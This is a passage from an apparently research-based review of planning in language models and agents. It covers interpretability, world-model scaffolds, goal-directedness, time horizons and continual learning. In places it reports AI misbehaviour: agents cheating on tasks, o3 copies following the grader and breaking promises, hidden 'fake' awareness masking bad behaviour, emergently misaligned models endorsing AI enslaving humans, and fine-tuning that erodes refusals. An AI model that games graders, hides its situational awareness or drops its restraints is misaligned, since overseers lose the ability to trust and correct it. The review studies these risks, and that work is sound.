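Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the position controlling the rhyme shifted from the last word of the first line to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The other models continued to use the first line directly, which is sensible while that line is still available. Each figure comes from only five pairs of lines, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large to be due to chance.

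Size therefore helps, but it isn't enough, since the 70-billion-weight Llama model showed no such handover. Training may matter too. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the text before it predicts the noun, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning it does, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan. The Sokoban network makes this plausible, but none of these studies measured planning in a language model before and after outcome-based training.

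### A workspace of unspoken words

The studies of rhyme looked for a particular plan in a particular place. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a more general method, the Jacobian lens, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It lists the words that a model's activations are disposed to make it say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

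J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector of activations at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging it over positions in 1,000 prompts removes the effects of any one context. Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

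In a couplet about a soldier marching into the night, the method showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model then wrote "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the model wrote "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so this newer model also planned backward from the rhyme.

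The same kind of swap worked on reasoning unrelated to rhyme. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represented "spider" without writing it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate idea took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model was using the idea before it had computed the answer.

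Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, which a theory in neuroscience describes as a small part of the brain's activity that is available to many processes at once. Typically about 25 words were active at a time, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Suppressing them had almost no effect on the model's multiple-choice test performance but badly damaged its ability to reason in multiple steps and write sonnets.

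A planner would need a shared store of intermediate ideas, but having one doesn't show that the model plans towards outcomes in the world. "Spider" is an intermediate fact used to reach an answer, and nothing in the example requires the model to choose an action by its effects. Some of the paper's safety tests come closer to showing this. Words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the workspace when the model's output did not mention them. Sometimes the workspace held words such as "fake", and removing them could bring out bad behaviour that the model had otherwise not shown. This shows that an unspoken belief about the situation can affect the model's behaviour, but not that the model predicts what each available action would lead to.

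| Finding | Sokoban network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A future state is readable before the action | Routes for the player and boxes | A coming rhyme or noun |
| Changing it redirects behaviour | Yes, in most test levels | Yes, in the Claude models and Gemma-3-27B at the line break, and over shorter distances in Qwen-3 |
| The plan contains the steps to the target | Yes, square by square | Earlier words adapt to the target, but no study found a full sequence of steps |
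| The network rejects a plan because of where it leads | Examples suggest so | Several candidate words can be active at once, but no study showed the model comparing their results |
| What the plan is about | Positions on a board | The model's own text |

### The search for an internal critic

If a language model had anything like the critic in Byrnes's account of the brain, its activations would contain an estimate of how well things are going, and that estimate would affect what the model did next.

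There is some evidence that language models estimate how well they can expect to do. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small group of "value neurons" encodes this estimate. Another small group, "dopamine neurons", encodes the difference between expected and actual progress, like the error δ in temporal-difference learning. For example, suppose a model makes a bad step partway through a proof, and its estimated chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.2. With no reward until the end and almost no discounting, δ is about 0 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5.

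It is uncertain whether a drop like this makes a language model switch approaches. The paper reports that its interventions tie the value neurons specifically to reward signals, and proposes using these neurons to measure the model's confidence. But the neurons could track confidence accurately without affecting the model's choices. A direct test would raise their activity while a model considers one of two approaches, and check whether it then picks that approach more often.

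An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that an unspoken decision can control a model's action, but it doesn't isolate an estimate of value that the model formed for itself. They showed a model a series of choices between A and B, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. The workspace held words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Exchanging these representations reversed the choice in both cases. However, the prompt already included the verdict on the outcome, and the researchers exchanged the resulting strategy rather than an estimate of value.

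Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour by suppressing its representation of the grader during training, but representing who will score an answer is different from estimating the score. Even if a language model did choose answers by estimating their scores, it could not correct its estimates after release because its weights are fixed.

### What these methods miss

Failing to detect a plan is only weak evidence that the model has none. The Jacobian lens in its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and no single token expresses a plan to migrate a database before the weekend. Planning could also happen outside the workspace. Sonnet 4.5 can keep its lines of text to roughly the right width, which requires some internal count of characters. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the numbers in the workspace, the model changed its answer to a question about line length but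 still broke lines in the same places. The lens might also miss a well-practised form of planning.

Interventions can also mislead in the other direction. Ma and Rui point out that a representation inserted by patching may affect the output even if the model wouldn't normally use that information there. This matters less for the rhyme result in Claude, because the researchers also suppressed plans the model had formed itself.

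Limited access to tools and model weights is a further obstacle. Hanna and Ameisen could study features only in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion weights, because suitable tools for larger open-weight models were scarce. Methods that need no new feature set can be used on larger models. Ma and Rui, for example, used patching on a 70-billion-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. But outsiders can't run such tests on models with private weights. For the Claude models, they depend on what Anthropic chooses to examine and publish. The newest model in any of these planning studies is Opus 4.6.

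The largest gap for agents is planning that the model writes out. Most of these experiments examine how a model gets from a prompt to a short answer, while an agent may write pages of reasoning before it acts. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the workspace harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They infer that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations. An agent could therefore carry out a long plan while representing very little of it internally at any one moment. A researcher who looked only at the activations behind a single command might find a representation of the next step but not of the outcome, because the model had written the prediction that led to the command in an earlier paragraph.

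## Tests of planning in what agents do

When an agent writes down its predictions, researchers can test its planning without examining the network's internals. They can check whether the predictions come true and whether the agent acts differently when a prediction changes. "Planning" can refer to three arrangements, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a plan in its reasoning and then acts, but nothing forces it to compare alternatives or follow the plan. In simulated choice, a scaffold has the model propose several actions, predict the result of each and score the predictions. The scaffold then carries out the action with the best score. In a third arrangement, a developer trains a model to predict how its environment will respond. This world model counts as part of a planner only if something uses its predictions to choose actions.

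### Simulated choice, step by step

Suppose a customer has ordered a desk and a lamp from an online shop and asks a web agent to cancel only the lamp. The order page has three buttons: "Cancel order", "Change items" and "Contact seller". The scaffold works like WebDreamer, the system that Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*

The language model first proposes some clicks and drops any that look irrelevant. In this case it keeps all three. For each click, it writes a short description of the page it expects to see. In response to another prompt, it scores that page 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if it would be going wrong. The scaffold repeats the prediction and scoring several times and averages the scores. The scores below are invented.

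| Click | Typical prediction | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel order | The shop cancels both items | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Change items | A list appears with a button to remove each item | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.67 |
| Contact seller | A message form opens | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.33 |

The scaffold clicks "Change items", reads the page that actually appears, and starts again from there. An agent that only matched words might have clicked "Cancel order" because the customer asked to cancel something.

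Now suppose the shop's help text explains that "Cancel order" lets customers tick the items they want to cancel. The predictions for "Cancel order" now score 0.5, 1 and 1, so its average rises to 0.83 and the scaffold clicks it. The request and the buttons are the same as before, so the change in the predictions determined the action. The model still selected the candidate actions for their plausibility, which it learned to judge largely from human text.

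### What simulation adds

Researchers have used language models as world models since at least 2023, when Hao and colleagues tried one on reasoning problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still said that prompting a language model to predict the next state rarely works without adaptation. Gu and colleagues got useful results using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, as a world model for websites.

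| Set of web tasks | Number of tasks | Agent that only reacts | Agent that simulates first | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |

Tree search tries actions for real and backs out of the bad ones. It did slightly better than simulation, but it works only in a sandbox that researchers can reset, which they can't do with a real shop after placing an order. Simulation's gain on Mind2Web-Live was five tasks, which could be chance, though simulation helped on all three test sets.

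To test whether the gain came from the predictions or just from a second look at the options, Gu and colleagues had the model score each click directly, without predicting its result. Most of the gain disappeared. They also found that predicting one click ahead worked best. At two or three clicks, the model proposed pressing buttons that the predicted page would not contain, and it started to rate every option as promising.

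Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used a trained world model to check an irreversible step before agents took it. In WebShop, a simulated shop, the task ends when the agent pays. Their agents could pay only if the world model predicted that the purchase would meet the request. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35%, GPT-5's from 51% to 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 64%. The two stronger agents gained little, and even less when the limit was 50 checks.

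In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model uses its current understanding of a game's rules to predict the next state and reward for each possible move. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) checks each prediction against rules written in code, and the agent revises its action until one passes or it reaches the revision limit. The agent therefore looks for an acceptable action rather than the best one.

Prediction can also shape training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) has a fixed model predict the results of proposed AI experiments from records of earlier ones. It also describes a related system, WMRL, that uses such predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, so what the system learns to propose depends partly on another model's predictions. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) aims to train the agent to look ahead internally before each action. If this succeeds, overseers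 will lose the written predictions and scores that a scaffold like WebDreamer's produces.

### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model, on what programs do as well as on their text. *CWM* (2025) describes the model's two main sources of training data. One is more than 120 million Python functions, with a record of how the variables change as each line runs. The other is 3 million records of software agents at work, including the agents' commands and the computer's responses.

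On short test functions, the model predicted 97% of the intermediate states exactly and got the final output right 88% of the time. With ordinary written reasoning, it got the output right 94% of the time but used more than twice as many tokens. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 67% of the time. When asked whether programs would ever stop running, it scored 37% if it answered directly and 94% if it reasoned first. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Written reasoning can therefore improve a model's predictions, but these results don't show that an agent acts on the predictions it writes.

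The team also trained smaller models on different mixtures of data, to see whether better prediction leads to better action.

| Training data | Correct predictions of a program's output | Real software bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Records of code changes | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution records | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus agent records | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on execution records made the model much better at predicting what programs do but no better at fixing them. Training on the agent records did help it fix bugs, but those records also show which commands to give, so the model could have improved by imitating them. A model like this may not use what it knows about consequences unless its training or scaffold connects that knowledge to a choice.

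The full-size model fixed 54% of the bugs in one attempt. Its success rate rose to 66% when it wrote 16 candidate repairs, ran tests on them and submitted the one that did best. It chose using the test results, so it didn't need to predict how well each repair would work. Coding agents can often work this way because they can try a change on a copy of the project first. Prediction matters more when an action is hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a live database.

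### How far ahead predictions stay accurate

Suppose a model gets each next state wrong with probability ε, and its errors are independent. The chance that all its predictions are right after t steps is

(1 − ε)^t

Li and colleagues measured how often a model predicted the next state exactly. The one-step figures in the table are theirs, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Predictor | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
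|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on simulated household tasks | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| The same type of model trained on the simulated shop | 79% | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, with no examples | 65% | 11% | 0.02% |

The formula underestimates how well plans work, because a prediction can differ from reality in ways that don't matter. Li and colleagues let agents act inside the world model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In three worlds with fixed rules, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as agents working in the real environment. In the shop, where search results are hard to predict, they succeeded only 67% as often. Giving the world model real search results to start from raised GPT-4o's ratio in the shop from 56% to nearly 100%.

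*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested longer predictions in three small simulated worlds. The language model made its first mistake after about 1.4 steps on average in one world, 2 in another and 11 in the third. None of its 24 twenty-step predictions was fully correct. Programs that simulated the same worlds got all 24 right, because a correct program makes no new errors as it runs. But many environments are hard to simulate with a program. In the text environments of *PatchWorld* (2026), the best program's predictions after five steps scored 0.58 for word overlap with the real text, where 1 is a perfect match.

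A planner can also make prediction errors worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner that optimises against an imperfect model may pick plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose an agent considers ten useless actions, and its world model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly predicting success for each. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Considering more options can therefore lead to worse choices unless the predictions improve.

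Better one-step prediction doesn't always lead to better planning either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model that isn't a language model, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner. With only three versions, the cause could have been some other difference between them, such as how much history each one used.

These limits apply to an agent that predicts many steps ahead without seeing any results in between. Most agents see the result of every action, so they can complete a long task by predicting only a few steps at a time.

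### Keeping to a goal

An agent may be able to plan and still not put its full ability into the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

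For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skills should allow 19 cm, and it builds a 17 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it gained 2 cm of the 4 cm that its skills should add over random choices. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

To estimate those skills, the researchers tested each part of the task separately, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements. They then simulated how well each model would do on the full task if it did every part as well as it had separately. Most models did worse than their simulated results. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a worse pair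 of towers.

In another task, 20% of the model's actions were replaced with random ones, and the updates it received sometimes included irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to bring out its full ability.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that were not using extended reasoning. They also tried reasoning models, but those often made up the environment's responses and carried on as if they were real. The tests measure only how a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity.

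A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings without making its task harder. The agent coped with these changes and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first, but irrelevant objects that resembled a goal could distract it.

Agents also make more mistakes as a long task goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. They may have lost track of the goal or misread their own earlier mistakes, or the later steps may have been harder.

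### What time horizons say about planning

METR's time horizons seem to show much greater persistence. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By METR's count, only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, so there is little data at that length.

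The hours measure how long a skilled person new to the project would take, and the agent may finish much sooner. METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent that completes such a task has to keep working towards the same result through many steps.

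An agent doesn't have to foresee the steps of a long task. It can try a repair, read the error message and try another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Agents also often write code in one go that a person would build up in stages, so a task that takes a person a long time may take an agent few decisions. An agent can also succeed by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results showed.

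The conversion into human hours adds more uncertainty. METR estimated in March 2026 that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

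The type of task matters even more. METR reported in January 2026 that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because of poor perception. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's next results, on longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are also far shorter than METR's chart implies.

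This weakness matters for planning because nobody can quickly check whether a research direction is good. An agent choosing a direction has to make its own estimate of a distant result's value, which is what the critic does in Byrnes's account of the brain.

### How consequentialist the planning is

The web agents that simulate actions before taking them are consequentialist in a limited sense. They choose actions by predicted results, but only from a short list and in pursuit of a user's goal. The evidence is weaker for agents that only write a plan. Written reasoning improves their predictions, but the single measurements of Gemini show that a model's action may not follow from what it wrote.

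In all these tests, the goal comes from the task. The scaffold in the lamp example scores progress towards what the customer asked for, and it stops when the task ends. The tests don't check whether an agent keeps pursuing a goal afterwards. They also can't rule out that training has given the agent another goal, as it seems to have done with the late copies of o3 that followed the grader.

Side effects influence the agent's choice only if the prediction includes them and they affect the score. Suppose that removing the lamp also cancels a discount on the desk. If the prediction leaves this out, or the scoring prompt asks only about the lamp, the agent will remove the lamp anyway. The scorer is a language model, so it might mark down a dishonest action without being told to. Gu and colleagues measured how many tasks succeeded, not how often the scorer does this.

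Norms have more influence on the list of candidates. The scaffold can't choose an action that the model never proposes, and a model that learned from human text will rarely propose something outrageous. If one in a thousand of its suggestions is a certain harmful click, that click has about a 0.3% chance of appearing among three candidates. Over a task with 100 such choices, it has a 26% chance of appearing at least once, and the scaffold will take it if the click's predicted result scores best. Reinforcement learning that makes such proposals more common would weaken this protection further, even if the scaffold and its scoring stayed the same.

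## Experiments that update a model's weights after training

The agents in the planning tests had fixed weights, so their networks did not change between tasks. Since 2025, researchers have built several methods that let a language model keep changing its weights, and they have mostly measured whether the model learns new facts and keeps its old skills. In separate work, researchers have measured how further training affects a model's restraints and found that these can weaken even when every training example is harmless.

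### Losing a skill and losing a restraint

Training changes a model in small steps. Each step follows a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight. Let g_new be the gradient for some new material and g_old the gradient for something the model already does well. A training step of size η on the new material changes the old error by about

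−η · (g_old · g_new)

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step reduces both errors. When they conflict, the dot product is negative and the step increases the old error. Ordinary training includes no check for this conflict because the old examples are no longer in the data.

Updating a model's weights after training can sharply reduce its performance on earlier tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the traditional remedies into three families. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training data, regularisation restricts changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, and architectural methods put new learning into new weights and freeze the old ones.

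A restraint, such as refusing to help with a crime, depends on the same weights as the model's skills, so a training step can overwrite it too. A test of skill won't detect this. Suppose Tally's developer starts retraining it every night on invoicing code. To separate the two kinds of loss, the developer could keep two fixed sets of tests and rerun both after each update. One set contains programming problems with known answers. The other contains choices, such as whether to report a failed test just before a deadline. If only the first score falls, Tally has forgotten a skill. If Tally solves as many problems as before but keeps quiet about failures more often, its values have drifted. The second set has to use tasks that the updated Tally can still do, since an agent that has forgotten how to rig a test will look honest whatever its values.

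### Training on self-written notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes the material for its own next update. They call this material a self-edit. In their main experiment, the model learned facts from short passages as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative self-edits, each a list of things that follow from the passage.
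2. For each self-edit, a copy of the model trains on it, using a small LoRA add-on.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edit that led to the greatest improvement earns a reward.
5. The original model trains on the rewarded self-edits, which makes it better at writing them.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Self-edits raised its accuracy to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after two rounds of it, with 50 passages per round and five self-edits per passage. The model reached slightly less, 46.3%, by training on notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

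In another SEAL experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked on visual puzzles, choosing from a menu of ways to vary the examples and settings for the update. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, all picked because the model could solve them after a suitable update.

The reward in SEAL shapes what the model learns from a text as well as how it writes. It depends only on the model's answers to questions about the passage, so a self-edit that also made the model slightly less honest would earn the same reward. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. That would make SEAL usable on any text, but it would weaken the outside check that stops a model from entrenching its own mistakes.

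*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any procedure that a system runs to improve its future version, which could include rewriting its scaffold. SEAL's models, however, choose only training data and settings, and a fixed routine applies them.

SEAL also has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages and updated it after each one, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely.

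### Weights that change at different speeds

Google's researchers tried to reduce forgetting by redesigning the network. As Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) explain in *Introducing Nested Learning*, a standard language model has two kinds of memory at opposite extremes. Its attention layers relate the tokens in the context window to one another and retain nothing after the session. Its feedforward layers hold what it learned in pretraining and then stay fixed. The paper behind the post, *Nested Learning* (2025), fills the space between them with a chain of blocks:

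y = B_k(… B₂(B₁(x)) …)

Each block updates its weights on its own schedule. If B₁ updates every 1,000 tokens and B₂ every 10,000, B₁ updates ten times for each B₂ update. Fast blocks can learn from the current session, while slow blocks preserve what the model learned over a much longer period.

Behrouz and Mirrokni tested the idea in an architecture called Hope. They report that it beat a standard transformer at predicting text and answering common-sense questions, and beat several rival designs at finding a detail in a long document. But using different speeds only postpones forgetting, because the network has no more capacity than before and the slow blocks eventually have to overwrite something.

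### Consolidation and dreaming

The next step was to give the model more capacity and a separate phase in which to use it. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) alternate between a wake phase, when the model takes in new material, and a sleep phase, when it takes in little or nothing and works on what it already has. They argue that a continual learner has no separate training and test time, so they adopt the fourth feature of brain-like AGI as a design principle.

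Sleep begins with consolidation. When a fast block is due for an update, the system calculates its new weights but does not yet apply them. It then makes a "student" version of the model that has the new weights in the fast block and a small, newly activated set of weights in the next slower block. The unchanged model is the teacher. Training adjusts only the newly activated weights until the student's output matches the teacher's, so the slower block stores what the fast block is about to lose. Training also rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher does. The system then applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights for reuse.

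Dreaming comes next and builds on SEAL. The model writes synthetic training texts, called dreams, about material it has recently seen. While it writes, the system activates a randomly chosen part of the network along with the relevant parts, to mix knowledge from different fields. The system then keeps the dreams with the highest gradient-based scores, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A dream earns a reward if the copy trained on it improves. Anthropic uses "dreaming" for a different process, in which Claude corrects its written notes between sessions, as Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes.

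Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test of learning from passages, with these results:

| Method | Correct after learning one passage | Correct after learning 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep, with four memory speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, an idea SEAL had introduced. On the visual puzzles, sleep scored 80% and SEAL scored 72.5%. With eight puzzles and five attempts at each, as in the original test, those scores equal 32 and 29 successes.

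Consolidation mattered more when the model had to learn several things in turn. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages missing from their pretraining. A model that relied on its context window lost most of its gains once it had to handle both. A model with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning led to catastrophic forgetting of at least one language.

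Google presented this work in a blog post on 27 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the post says that the method works within a fixed architecture and under human-set training rules, and mentions no plan to use it in a product. Nobody outside the team had replicated the results. Another paper called *Language Models Need Sleep*, by a different group (Lee, McLeish and colleagues), describes a model that converts its recent context into weights before clearing that context, mainly to reduce the computation needed for long tasks.

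If companies adopt such methods, mistakes will become harder to undo. According to Search Engine Journal, a false fact is easy to correct while it is in fast memory, but after consolidation someone has to remove it from the weights without damaging anything else, which is an unsolved problem. The same would apply to a bad habit, so consolidation could turn partial value drift into full value drift.

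None of this work shows whether that happens. The main experiments on SEAL and on sleep measured only ability, as did the experiments listed in *Nested Learning*. If 200 updates improved a model's answers but also made it more willing to deceive, these tests would detect only the improvement.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

The best measurements of how weight updates affect a model's restraints come from research on fine-tuning. Earlier studies found that as few as ten training examples could compromise a model's safety training, and that ordinary, well-meant data could also weaken it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the weakening of safety training as a continual learning problem, in which a model must stay aligned while learning a sequence of tasks.

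They measure alignment separately from skill in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to get the model to comply succeeds. The other measure, VISAGE, indicates how secure the refusals are. It shifts the model's weights by varying amounts α in 100 random directions, finds the attack success rate S(α) after each shift, and takes the average of

100% − S(α)

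over the shifts for which S(α) is below 100%. A high score means that the model keeps refusing even when its weights move. Alignment drift after t updates is the original model's VISAGE score minus the current one.

In the first experiment, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from a collection of harmless instructions. They chose the examples at random or by the size of the gradient each one produced.

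| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

The examples with large gradients had harmless content. Many were questions with one-word answers, to which a chat assistant would normally reply with a paragraph. Training the model to answer so briefly required large changes to its weights, and these seem to have also undone part of its safety training. After training on such examples, the models' outputs were closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the aligned one.

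Bach and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in sequence. The final attack success rate was 16.6% for the baseline, 11.8% with random selection and 6.0% when training used the 20% of each batch closest to the median gradient. Using only 10% of each batch lowered it to 2.7%, with no loss in task performance. Selecting which examples a model trains on can therefore prevent much of the damage to safety without extra safety data.

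These results fit only part of Byrnes's dilution argument. He expects new training to wear away the kindness a model learned from human text. In this experiment, the training first wore away behaviour added after pretraining, and the model moved back towards imitating human text. It lost some of its refusals, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it acquired ruthless aims. The training was also imitative, whereas Byrnes is concerned about long training on an objective.

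The sleep framework may select the dreams that do the most damage, because it keeps those with the largest gradients, and Bach and colleagues found that large gradients went with the most damage. A model's own dreams may still be safer than someone else's terse answers, because their style already matches the model's. Researchers could check this by running the same refusal tests before and after a sleep phase.

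### Bad examples that change more than refusals

Fine-tuning can also give a model new tendencies. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

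In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. The original model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that harms its users without telling them. This matches the later finding that giving a model permission to hack reduces the wider effects of reward hacking.

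The misaligned model still refused most openly harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them, so an attack success rate would miss much of the change. A developer who updates an agent every night needs to test what it says and does unprompted and how it treats its users, as well as what it refuses. If the agent learns from its work, the worrying training examples would be ordinary jobs in which it did something wrong without consequence.

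### How far a model moves

The damage from an update depends partly on how far it moves the model, and reinforcement learning can achieve its aim with a smaller move than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Suppose a model already passes a check with probability p. The nearest model that always passes gives the same successful answers in the same proportions and drops the failures. Its KL divergence from the original is

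ln(1/p)

At p = 0.5 the divergence is about 0.7. Suppose the developer instead trains the model to reproduce an expert's answer word for word, and the original model would have written that exact text once in 10²⁰ attempts. The divergence is then about 46, even if the expert's answer is no better than the model's own.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found this difference in practice. When supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did equally well on a new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less, and the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. The mathematics results from Behrouz and colleagues show a similar pattern, though they concern the skill being trained rather than older ones. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score in three of six cases (two sizes of Qwen model, each tested on three competitions), while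 a standard reinforcement-learning method never lowered it.

The source of the answers a model trains on seems to matter more than the name of the training method. SEAL rewards successful self-edits by fine-tuning the model on them, so it uses supervised training techniques on the model's own text. The one-word answers in the study by Bach and colleagues did harm because they were so different from what the model would have written.

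Even a small change to a model's weights can change what the model chooses, as it did with o3's broken promises. Reinforcement learning probably preserves old skills better than supervised training does, but it can be worse for the model's values when it rewards the wrong behavior.

### Character training between updates

Instead of preventing drift, a developer could keep correcting it, as in Jackson and colleagues' protocol of daily character training. Whether it can hold for long depends on how quickly each process acts. Suppose that a day's work moves a model one unit from its intended character, and that the evening's training removes a share c of whatever distance has built up. The distance after each evening settles at

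(1 − c) / c

If c is 20%, the model's distance in the evening never exceeds about 4 units, however many months it works. If c is 1%, the distance approaches 99 units. Without character training, the distance would grow by one unit every day.

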